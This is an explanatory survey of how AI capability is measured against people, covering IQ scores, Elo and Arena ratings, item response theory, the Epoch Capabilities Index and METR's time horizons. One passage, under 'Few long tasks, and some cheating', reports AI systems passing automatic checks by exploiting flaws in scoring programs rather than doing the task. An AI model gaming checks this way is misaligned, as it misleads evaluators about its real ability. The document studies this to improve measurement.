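The sample would be demographically representative of adults who have completed upper secondary education, equivalent to an American high-school diploma. This group is much broader than the 2023 reference group of skilled adults, which makes a large difference for specialised knowledge. Suppose one adult in 200 has trained as a lawyer, and every lawyer knows more law than any non-lawyer. A system at the 99th percentile of adults would then know less law than every lawyer. The protocol is therefore better suited to faculties everyone uses, such as attention, than to knowledge few people acquire.

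Burnell and colleagues describe a system that scores above the median on all ten faculties as matching at least half the sample. That is true for each faculty separately, but far fewer than half of people would score above the median on all ten. Only one person in 1,024 would if the faculties were unrelated, or one in 11 if every pair had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed bell curves. Scoring above the median on everything is therefore a more demanding standard than it sounds, and scoring at the 99th percentile on everything is more demanding still. Even if a system did the latter, Burnell and colleagues would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions, because no practical sample captures the full range of human ability. They also considered requiring a system to match the best score in the sample, but point out that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify.

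### All adults, trained workers or the best specialists

The right comparison group depends on what someone wants to decide.

| Question | Suitable group | Useful result |
|---|---|---|
| Could the system help ordinary people with something they can't do now? | a representative sample of adults, with and without the system | how many more of them succeed |
| Could it take over work from employees? | people who do the job now, with their usual tools and time | the share of jobs done acceptably, and the cost |
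| Could it advance a field? | the leading specialists, on unsolved problems | what it solves that they have not |

Comparisons go wrong when the answer to one of these questions is used to answer another. A chatbot that explains a tenancy agreement better than 95 per cent of adults may be very useful to tenants, most of whom would otherwise have no help. But that result is almost no help in deciding whether a law firm could do without its junior lawyers. The firm would also need to know how often the system makes serious mistakes, which a percentile for average performance doesn't measure.

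Specialists are also a poor comparison group for some questions. A system that performs worse than the world's best virologists could still be dangerous in the hands of someone with no training, because that person would otherwise have only their own knowledge and an internet search. The relevant comparison for this risk is between untrained people with and without the system.

Definitions of AGI also differ in which people they compare AI with. *Superhuman?* mentions a definition that requires a machine to do any task better than a human, but accepts a single performance as superhuman if it beats most people, or even most experts. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a later piece from One Useful Thing, sets the standard as an AI "as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks" that one can do with a computer, and judges that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 almost meets it. The model could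 do so and still be well behind the best experts at every one of those tasks, and behind most experts at quite a few.

### IQ scores for AI systems

IQ is the most familiar human scale, so people have tried it on machines. The website Tracking AI, run by the journalist Maxim Lott, gives chatbots the pattern puzzles from an online test by the Norwegian branch of Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, and publishes an IQ for each. Each chatbot gets the IQ that a person with the same number of correct answers would receive. But several things that give the number its meaning for people are missing for chatbots.

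One is the age band. A chatbot has no age, and the choice of band can change a score by 10 points, as in the example of the 75-year-old.

IQ norms also assume that the test-taker hasn't seen the questions before. The puzzles are public, so a model's training data may include them or discussions of their answers. Tracking AI also uses puzzles that have never been online. This is the right remedy, but a new set of puzzles needs its own norm sample before anyone can convert the answers into IQ points.

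The test conditions also differ. A model that can't interpret images reliably may receive the puzzles as written descriptions, which removes the visual part of the problem and adds a reading task. Nobody has normed the test on people who took it in that form.

An IQ test can't measure differences in ability above its highest score. If the scale stops at 145, a model that answers every question correctly gets 145, and so does a much better model. Harder questions would separate the two, but norming those questions would require testing people with extremely rare ability.

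The biggest problem with giving a model an IQ score is that the score may not predict what it does for a person. Psychologists care about a person's result on pattern puzzles because people who do well on them also tend to do well on tests of vocabulary, memory and arithmetic, and at school and work. Those correlations come from studies of people and, as Brooks argued about running robots, need not hold for machines. Researchers would have to show that the test measures the same thing in models as in people, a condition called measurement invariance. Until they do, "this model has an IQ of 130" can mean only that the model solved as many of these puzzles as a person at about the 98th percentile of the norm sample. A clearer report would give the number of puzzles the model solved, beside the results of named groups of people who received them in the same form.

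## Ratings estimated from games and test answers

A chess rating requires only a record of who beat whom, whereas an IQ requires a norm sample of people. People and machines could therefore share one chess scale if they played each other often enough. The same method works for exams if one treats each question as an opponent that the test-taker either beats or loses to. Several of the best-known single-number scores for AI systems are calculated in this way, from either games or test answers.

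### The Elo rating

The physicist Arpad Elo devised his rating system for American chess players around 1960. The formula now in common use follows from one assumption about odds:

1. Assume that odds multiply along a chain. If one player beats a second ten times for every loss, and the second does the same to a third, the first player's odds against the third are 100 to 1.
2. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so one can give each player a rating and let the gaps add up along the chain. By convention, each gap of 400 points multiplies the odds by 10. A player who is d points ahead has odds of 10^(d/400) to 1.
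3. Odds of x to 1 mean x wins in every x + 1 games. The expected score per game is therefore 10^(d/400)/(10^(d/400) + 1), which simplifies to 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A draw counts as half a win.

| Rating gap | Odds for the stronger player | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 100 | 1.8 to 1 | 64% |
| 200 | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |
| 2,000 | 100,000 to 1 | 99.999% |

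The last row compares a beginner rated 800 with one of the world's best players, rated 2800. The odds of 100,000 to 1 come from multiplying the 10 to 1 odds for each of five 400-point steps, not from observed games between such players, so small errors in each step compound. If the true odds at every step were 8 to 1, the overall odds would be about 33,000 to 1, and if they were 12 to 1, about 249,000 to 1.

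After each game, a player's rating changes by K times the difference between the actual and the expected score, where K is a number the organisers choose. Suppose K is 20 and a player rated 1600 beats one rated 1800. The winner's expected score was 0.24, so the winner gains 20 × 0.76, or about 15 points, and the loser drops by the same amount. The average rating of a closed group therefore stays at the level set by the organisers' choice of starting ratings.

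Elo predictions depend only on the difference between two ratings, so the ratings have no true zero. A top player's rating of 2800 is 3.5 times a beginner's 800. If everyone had started 1,000 points higher, the ratings would be 3800 and 1800, a ratio of 2.1, but every prediction would be the same. Ratios of odds don't change in this way. A player rated 2800 has ten times the odds of beating any given opponent that a player rated 2400 has, though this doesn't mean the first player is ten times as good at chess. The forum essay *General capability* makes the same point, that Elo gaps have a real meaning as winning chances but none outside contests.

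The size of a point also depends on what counts as a game. A player with a 100-point lead wins 64 per cent of games. If the organisers rated best-of-nine matches instead, and there were no draws, the same player would win 81 per cent of them, and the lead would be about 250 points. More luck in the game would shrink the lead. So it makes no sense to say that a program 300 points ahead of the best human at one game is further ahead than one 200 points ahead at another.

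### Pools without links

Magnus Carlsen's 2882, reached in 2014, is the highest rating a human has had in classical chess. Rating lists for chess engines, the programs that choose moves, put the strongest above 3500, but those ratings come from games between engines. Adding 300 points to every rating on such a list would not change the results it predicts for those games, so the difference between an engine's rating and Carlsen's has no clear meaning.

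Only games between people and chess engines can establish the rating gap between them, but engines are so much stronger that the estimate depends on a handful of draws. Suppose a grandmaster plays an engine 100 times, draws twice and loses the rest. The score of 1 per cent implies a gap of 798 points. With one draw the implied gap would be 920 points, and with none it would be infinite.

The Arena leaderboard (formerly Chatbot Arena) applies the method to language models. A visitor types a request, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. A lead of 100 points means that the higher-rated model would get about 64 per cent of the votes between the two. No people compete, so Arena ratings cannot be used to tell whether a model is above or below human level. People could be rated too if they answered the same requests, but visitors would easily spot them because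 they answer slowly.

Votes also measure preference, and a visitor may prefer a fluent answer to a correct one. The rating gaps depend on the mix of requests too. If visitors asked only easy questions that every model answered well, the votes would split almost evenly and the gaps would shrink.

Ratings and percentage scores can rank models differently even on the same test. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives both for five models on AA-Briefcase, a test of office work. Three of them score between 61.2 and 61.8 per cent on the marking criteria, but their Elo ratings are 1611, 1669 and 1800. The model rated 1800 has the lowest percentage score of the three, but it would be expected to win 75 per cent of comparisons with the model rated 1611.

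### Item response theory

Psychologists developed item response theory (IRT), as Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* explains, to separate a test-taker's ability from the difficulty of the test. In its common form, the chance that a person of ability θ answers a question correctly is

1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where b is the question's difficulty and a is its slope, which determines how sharply the chance rises with ability. Someone whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50 per cent chance. With a slope of 1, this is the Elo formula in different units, with one unit of ability worth about 174 Elo points.

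Suppose Dana and Eli each answer two of three questions correctly.

| Question | Difficulty | Slope | Dana | Eli |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0.5 | right | wrong |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | right | right |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | wrong | right |

The best estimate of each person's ability is the value that makes their answers most likely. In this model, a person's expected score at that ability equals their actual score, with each question weighted by its slope. Dana's weighted score is 0.5 + 1, or 1.5. At an ability of 0.5, her chances of answering the three questions correctly are 68, 62 and 27 per cent, so her expected weighted score is 0.5 × 0.68 + 1 × 0.62 + 2 × 0.27, which is also 1.5. Her estimated ability is therefore 0.5. Eli's weighted score is 3, so his estimated ability is about 1.9.

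So Eli gets a much higher estimate for the same number of correct answers, because question 3 separates strong from weak test-takers more sharply than question 1. Its difficulty alone would not have helped him. If all three slopes were equal, the estimates would be identical, whichever questions the two had missed. Difficulty matters when people take different tests, since half marks on a hard paper then indicate more ability than half marks on an easy one. (Three answers are of course far too few for a reliable estimate.)

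The zero is a convention, as on the benchmark scale described earlier. The unit is also a convention, because doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every slope leaves each chance of a correct answer unchanged.

The spacing is also a choice, because we can replace every value x with e^x, as we did for benchmarks, and still get the same predictions. With a slope of 1, the formula for the chance of a correct answer becomes ability/(ability + difficulty). For example, an ability of 2 and a difficulty of 0 become 7.4 and 1, so the chance is 7.4/8.4, or 88 per cent, the same as in the original formula.

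### Accuracy and ability as rival theories

In average accuracy, capability means the share of a particular set of questions that a system gets right, while in IRT it means a latent ability that would also show up on other questions. Jo and Wilson argue that these are different theories of capability, and that evaluators should say which one they hold before interpreting a score.

They tested seven small open models on two collections of tasks, with several wordings of each question. Accuracy and IRT mostly ranked the models in the same order, but IRT separated some models that accuracy could not, and did so with fewer questions. One Qwen model was equally accurate on a word-category task and a sarcasm-recognition task, but IRT gave it a lower ability on the sarcasm task because those questions were easier.

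A third family of theories describes capability as a list of skills. The problem 3 + 4 − 1 needs both addition and subtraction, and someone who has mastered only one of them will usually fail. Jo and Wilson fitted two models of this kind to the same answers. The AI systems' social reasoning scores were markedly higher in one model than in the other, because some of their failures could be attributed to a lack of world knowledge instead.

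Jo and Wilson don't think any one theory is best. Accuracy seems right for a company whose future work will look like the test questions, since it wants to know how many such questions the system will get right. Latent ability is more useful for comparing systems that took different tests, if one trusts the model that links the tests.

### From 38 benchmarks to one index

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Anson Ho and colleagues at the research organisation Epoch AI and at Google DeepMind, aims to link different tests by treating each benchmark as a single question. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1. System A scores 88 per cent on the first and 50 per cent on the second, so the second is two units harder. System B takes only the second and scores 88 per cent. B is therefore two units above A, and its expected score on the first benchmark is 98 per cent.

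The real calculation used 1,324 scores from 179 systems on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairings. A computer adjusted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together to bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the actual ones. Ho and colleagues fixed the origin and unit by setting the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common sense, at 0 and its slope at 1. On this scale, GPT-4's capability was 1.60 and GPT-5's was 2.65. Because these numbers mean little by themselves, Ho and colleagues suggest thinking in "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jumps". OpenAI's o1-mini, at 2.16, was about half a jump above GPT-4.

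Estimates at the top of the scale are the least reliable. Few systems do well on the newest benchmarks, so most scores fall on the flat lower part of the curve, and Ho and colleagues think they somewhat overestimated how hard those benchmarks are.

Epoch AI turned the method into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 41 benchmarks according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Google DeepMind funded the original paper, but the index is Epoch AI's own product. It has a different origin and unit, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These values come from Epoch AI's list at the start of September 2026:

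| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 151.3–155.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 161.1 | 158.7–164.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 161.6 | 158.9–164.7 |

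The last three intervals overlap almost completely, so their order is not worth much.

Two indices built by the same method may still not be directly comparable, like ratings from the separate chess pools. Anthropic calculates its own ECI, mostly from internal benchmarks. According to a page of notes titled *Epoch AI* but not written by that organisation, too few scores connect the internal and public data to compare the two indices directly.

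### What "15 points a year" means

The best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*. In the September list, the rate since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024 is 14 points a year.

Fifteen points is three-quarters of the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. The effect of a gain that size on a score depends on the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which have the same difficulty (145.4) but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A system that scores 50 per cent on both and then gains 15 points should reach 77 per cent on WeirdML and 96 per cent on ARC-AGI.

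Epoch AI set the ECI's unit by fixing the scores of two AI models. If it had fixed them at 100 and 200, a gain of 15 points a year would be 75 points a year. ECI points are therefore unrelated to IQ points, 15 of which make one standard deviation among people. The ECI also has no true zero, so a gain of 15 points is not a 15 per cent improvement.

Epoch AI says that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 on the ECI should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, but that other things people care about need not grow linearly with the index. At the ECI's launch, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. On that basis, if the index rose by a steady 15 points a year, the length of task that AI systems can complete would grow eightfold every year.

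The claim that progress nearly doubled in speed depends on the spacing of the scale, but not on its origin or unit, which cancel when one rate is divided by the other. The statistical model determines that spacing, so *General capability* compares it to the spacing of IQ scores. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports an acceleration of 90 per cent in the ECI but only 40 per cent in the time horizon. *Have AI capabilities accelerated* explains that Epoch AI's analysts take the logarithm of the time horizon to make the trend roughly straight. Both measures sped up in 2024, which is decent evidence that something changed, but the size of the change depends on the scale.

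### Placing people on the scale

The same method can rate people as well as AI models. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* collected published human scores and entered each group of people as if it were another AI model. It then drew a straight line through the ratings of the leading AI systems to see when the line crossed each group's rating. Its numbers are not ECI points, and its scale has a different zero from Ho and colleagues' scale.

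| Group | Capability | Main human scores behind it | Crossing date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | crowd workers on two tests: 35% on MMLU, 88% on ScienceQA | December 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | four tests, including one doctoral student's 40% on hard mathematics problems | February 2024 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | 70% and 81% on GPQA Diamond, and an estimate of 90% for MMLU | May 2025 |
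| Committee of experts | 2.97 | 35% on FrontierMath by several teams together, and the rate at which finance experts agreed | not given |
| Top performer | 4.53 | 90% by one mathematician, 90% by one player of a picture-based geography test | October 2027 (forecast) |

GPT-5, the strongest system in the data, was rated 2.81. The 95 per cent interval for the last crossing runs from May 2027 to March 2028, but it leaves out uncertainty about the top performers' ratings. This matters a lot because those ratings depend on two scores. The crossing dates imply that AI systems gained about 0.8 units a year. If both top performers had scored 95 per cent instead of 90, on benchmarks with a slope of 1, they would be rated 0.75 units higher and the forecast crossing would come almost a year later.

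The choice of benchmarks matters as much. The researchers removed 8 of the 38 benchmarks, including ARC-AGI and HellaSwag, because they were designed to be easy for people and hard for machines. With those 8 included, the average person was rated above the domain experts. The experts had mostly taken difficult science tests. Most of the average person's scores came from tests on which AI systems did poorly, so the calculation treated those scores as signs of high ability.

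One reader objected that average people, generalists and experts all still have jobs, so AI cannot have passed them in any ordinary sense. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab said it was claiming only that the systems match these groups' accuracy on closed technical questions. That claim is defensible, but labels like "Domain Expert" could lead readers to think AI matches experts more broadly.

### Have the 2026 results overtaken the forecast?

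In late August 2026 the same group published *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), which replaces the single scale with four. One of the four covers older question-answering tests that nobody has run on the newest systems. On scientific knowledge and reasoning, the estimated probability that the leading systems are now above each human group, including the top performers, is 0.85 to 0.95. The forecast for October 2027 therefore looks too late for that kind of question. The probabilities are based partly on a chemistry test where the best system scored 81 per cent and specialists with doctorates scored 43. The system's score probably reflects how much it can recall across the whole field more than how well it would do research.

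The new analysis also puts every AI system since 2023 above the human groups on the science scale. In the earlier analysis, AI passed domain experts only in May 2025. Much of that difference must come from how the researchers arranged the data, because the older systems had not changed.

On abstract puzzles, the leading systems are probably better than the average person and about level with skilled generalists. If the trend stays linear, they would reach the level of domain experts by spring 2027 and pass the top performers by mid-2028. On long practical tasks, such as repairing software, they were just reaching the level of skilled generalists when the analysis appeared, and the trend would take them past committees of experts by mid-2027.

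These placements come from six of the ten runs of the calculation. The other four fit the scores equally well but put the leading systems still below average people on puzzles and close to passing every human group on practical tasks. The data are not enough to show which runs are right, because only 6 per cent of the possible scores exist and the researchers had to assume in advance that, for instance, experts are at least as good as generalists at everything. Giving the hard benchmarks to ordinary people and the easy ones to experts would probably do more to resolve this than a better statistical model.

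## Human working time as a measure of AI capability

METR's time horizons express AI capability in human working time because everyone knows how long an hour is, whereas Elo ratings and ECI scores come in units that people use for nothing else. A system's 50 per cent horizon is the time skilled people need for tasks that the system completes in half of its attempts.

### METR's method

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure. Their procedure has five steps:

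1. Collect tasks of very different lengths. The first suite had 170, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
2. Time skilled people on each task and take the geometric mean of the successful attempts. If three people need 30, 60 and 120 minutes, this is the cube root of 30 × 60 × 120, or 60 minutes.
3. Run the AI system about eight times on each task, and count each run as a success or a failure.
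4. Fit a logistic curve to the results, with the logarithm of human time on the horizontal axis.
5. Read off the human time at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

These are some of the tasks:

| Task | Human time |
|---|---|
| Pick out the shell script from four file names | 3 seconds |
| Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute |
| Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation | 9 minutes |
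| Write a program that converts data to another format, working out the rules from examples | 56 minutes |
| Speed up a program for testing trading strategies, aiming for a factor of 30 | 8 hours |

The formula for the curve is

chance of success = 1/(1 + e^(−β(log h − log t))),

where t is the human time, h is the horizon and β determines how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50 per cent. This is the formula from item response theory, with the logarithm of human time in place of a difficulty estimated from the test-takers' answers.

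Suppose a system succeeds in 80 per cent of its runs on 15-minute tasks and 20 per cent on four-hour tasks. Its odds of success are 4 to 1 on the short tasks and 1 to 4 on the long ones, a sixteenfold fall. Four hours is four doublings of 15 minutes, and on a logistic curve each doubling changes the odds by the same factor, so each one halves them.

| Human time | Odds of success | Chance of success |
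|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 1 hour | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 2 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

The system's 50 per cent horizon is one hour, and its 80 per cent horizon is 15 minutes. Real results don't lie exactly on a curve, so a computer finds the curve that fits them best. For OpenAI's o1, the best-fitting curve crosses 50 per cent at about 39 minutes.

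### The values so far

Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had grown from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025. They doubled every 207 days, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists some later estimates from METR:

| System | Released | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
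| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

From the first row to the last, the horizon became 180 times as long in 35 months, which is one doubling every 4.7 months.

These figures measure how long people take to do the tasks. AI systems usually take much less time, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where METR publishes its estimates. Many short tasks also don't add up to a long one. Solving 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems counts as doing a one-hour task 1,000 times, not as doing a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could have shared the work.

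### What a doubled horizon means

Working time has a true zero, so ratios between task lengths are meaningful. But a system with a four-hour horizon doesn't necessarily have twice the ability of one with a two-hour horizon. A system able to do everything human experts can do, however long it takes them, would have an infinite horizon, as Kwa and colleagues point out, but its ability would still be finite.

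Even equal multiples of the time horizon may not be equal improvements. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. They used the record of which systems solved each task to estimate how hard it was for AI, then compared that with how long the task takes humans. METR's method assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian found that this was roughly true over most of the range, but that difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

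Part of the reason may be that short tasks include steps that take time but add little difficulty. METR staff watched recordings of 50 human attempts and found that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three-quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

Nguyen and Fithian also calculated an ability score for each system without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's corrected horizons did. METR's chart therefore seems to record the systems' relative ability on this suite well, even where its minutes are inaccurate. It is harder to tell whether equal steps on the chart are equal gains in capability. The forum essay *General capability* argues that no existing measure of AI has this property.

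### Why the 80 per cent horizon is so much shorter

AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with the METR researcher David Rein, reports a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The model's 80 per cent horizon on the same suite was 27 minutes, shorter by a factor of nearly 11.

The size of this gap depends on how steeply the curve falls. If each doubling of task length had halved Opus 4.5's odds, as in the worked example, its 80 per cent horizon would have been a quarter of its 50 per cent horizon, or about 72 minutes. Its actual 80 per cent horizon was 27 minutes, so each doubling cut the odds by only about a third. The system completed some long tasks but also failed quite often on much shorter ones. Most curves are steeper. The average slope in METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) implies an 80 per cent horizon about a fifth as long as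 the 50 per cent one, and Kwa and colleagues report that it is between a sixth and a quarter as long.

The choice of success rate can therefore change the apparent progress between two systems. GPT-5's horizons on the original suite were 2 hours and 17 minutes at 50 per cent and 25 minutes at 80 per cent, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. Opus 4.5 more than doubled the horizon at 50 per cent but lengthened the one at 80 per cent by only 8 per cent. The 50 per cent comparison matters more to someone who can easily check the work and discard the failures, while the 80 per cent comparison matters more to someone who has to rely on the result.

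The psychologist Gary Marcus sides with the second user in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objecting that 50 per cent is a low bar and that reliability has been the central weakness of generative AI. METR replies that the 50 and 80 per cent horizons show very similar trends, and that measuring a 99 per cent horizon would take many more tasks, most of them very short. The tasks would also have to be almost flawless. If 2 per cent were broken and impossible to pass, a perfect system would score 98 per cent and have no 99 per cent horizon. This is a good reason not to publish the number, but a buyer who needs 99 per cent reliability still has no measurement to use.

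A model with a 50 per cent success rate may solve some tasks every time and others never. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. With three attempts per task, it would therefore solve at most about two-thirds of them, whereas a model with an independent 50 per cent chance on every attempt would solve 88 per cent at least once.

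### The people METR timed

The scale is defined by the working times of professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They averaged about five years of relevant experience, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. METR paid them bonuses for completing a task and for doing so faster than others. It timed its own employees on the tasks that took under a minute.

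In the 2025 paper, only 286 of the professionals' 558 attempts on the longer tasks succeeded. Kwa and colleagues left the failures out of the task times because many had causes that don't apply to AI systems. Some people lacked the expertise for a particular task or seemed to get bored, and the pay scheme encouraged people to abandon a difficult task and try another.

Leaving out failed attempts makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Suppose ten people attempt a task. Four finish in three hours, and the other six, who would have needed eight hours, give up. METR would rate this as a three-hour task, which would understate the ability of a system that solved it. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this bias and say it is greatest for long tasks.

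*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimated how much such choices matter. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, but this possible bias has not been tested. It would make those tasks look too short compared with the easy ones, and the horizons would have grown faster than the chart shows.

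For forecasts, a steady trend in the horizon matters more than an accurate level. Kwa and colleagues calculate that o1's horizon would need eight doublings to reach a working month of 167 hours, or 4.8 years at 218 days per doubling. If o1's true horizon were half the measured length, it would need one more doubling, which would add 0.6 years. A doubling time twice as long would add 4.8 years.

METR also applied its method to the professionals whose working times set the scale. Their time horizon was around 1.5 hours, even though they had up to eight hours of paid time per task. Taken literally, this would mean that o3, with a horizon of 110 minutes, had already overtaken them. Kwa and colleagues consider the human figure artificially low for the same reasons that led them to discard the failed attempts. It does show that "a one-hour task" took an hour for the people who finished it, and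 that many people did not finish.

### Newcomers and maintainers

Familiarity with a project can affect working time even more than skill. METR took several real problems from one of its own software projects and compared how long they took the people who maintain the code and outside contractors. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. Another took a maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor 113, and the contractor's solution still needed changes.

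These differences are much larger than the twofold gap between the faster and slower halves of programmers in Prechelt's data, but they come from only four problems.

The AI systems' results were consistent with the contractors' times but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. The maintainers' easiest problem, adding comments to ten files, took them under 5 minutes, but the systems failed it in all of about 30 runs. A 90-minute horizon on METR's scale may therefore correspond to only 5 to 18 minutes of a maintainer's work, so METR advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that a new employee or freelancer could complete in two hours.

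### Few long tasks, and some cheating

To measure a system's horizon, METR needs tasks that the system fails as well as tasks that it completes. Tasks that the best systems fail have become difficult to find. The suite that METR (2026) introduced in January has 228 tasks, of which 31 take humans eight hours or more. Only 5 of those 31 have measured human times. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29 per cent of tasks in the whole suite rely on an expert's estimate instead of a measured time.

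As a result, the estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 has a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could be real or a statistical artefact. In May, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

Cheating makes the top of the scale even more uncertain. A system can sometimes pass an automatic check without doing the task, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. METR searches for such runs with software and by hand, and human reviewers decide whether to rescore them. Counting a cheating run as a success rather than a failure raises the estimate. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the horizon is 11.3 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how one scores the cheating. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest,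 a gap of more than four doublings, or a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months.

### Different kinds of work

Nathan Witkin, one of the measure's harshest critics, thinks it shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. In *Against the METR graph*, he objects that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people.

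Kwa and colleagues had already listed several differences between their tasks and real work. In their tasks, a program does all the scoring, nobody else is involved, resources are rarely scarce, single mistakes seldom ruin the result, and the environment changes only when the AI system acts on it. To see how much these differences mattered, they rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness". AI systems did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but had improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy ones. This supports the measured rate of improvement better than the measured level of capability. Even the messiest tasks were scored automatically, so the result can't rule out slower progress on work that only people can judge.

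METR found that time horizons grew exponentially in several domains outside software, but at different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. In some domains the measure works poorly. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR found little relation between human time and AI success in understanding videos, and that another group found the same for a broad range of workplace tasks. If long tasks are no harder for a system than short ones, its success curve is nearly flat, and a small change in its success rate can move its 50 per cent time horizon by hours.

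### Horizons inside AI companies

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam draws on records of how AI companies use their own systems for real work. He calculates 80 per cent horizons of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his allowance for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Horizons extrapolated from METR's chart and capability indices are 41 and 33 times as long.

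Familiarity could account for much of this gap. METR found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. If the companies' task lengths reflect the speed of their own experienced staff, adjusting for this difference would reduce the gap at OpenAI from a factor of 33 to between 2 and 7. The rest could come from messier work or errors in the extrapolation.

Naam's evidence on growth is harder to explain this way, because a constant difference between newcomers and experienced staff would change the level of the horizon but not its growth rate. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. Still, a few months at one company is a short record compared with seven years of benchmark results.

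### Tasks that need judgement

In November 2026, METR updated its tests with new evaluations that focus on abilities relevant to AI research, presented in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities continued to grow exponentially, but AI systems did worse on tasks that required judgement than on coding. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. The systems were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

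These results support the critics' view that success on tidy tasks doesn't carry over fully to open-ended work. They don't show that judgement is improving slowly, because showing that would require results from several generations of systems on the same tasks.

### Comparing costs instead of times

Many research problems have no natural pass mark, because a better solution is always possible. For these problems, METR has proposed an "expenditure horizon", described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. It is the budget at which an AI system and human researchers would achieve the same improvement. The AI system is more cost-effective at smaller budgets, and human researchers are more cost-effective at larger ones.

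METR tried the measure on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Interviews with two leading contributors suggested that a 1 per cent speed-up takes about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. Six AI systems then tried to improve on a highly optimised entry, with up to $10,000 to spend per run. Their estimated expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. The two best systems, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, achieved speed-ups of about 1 and 1.5 per cent.

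The human cost is very uncertain, and a single contest is weak evidence about other research. A doubled expenditure horizon, like a doubled time horizon, does not mean that ability has doubled. The expenditure horizon could rise because the system had better ideas, because it became cheaper to run, or because researchers' wages went up.

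## Difficulty measured by rarity among people or by search effort

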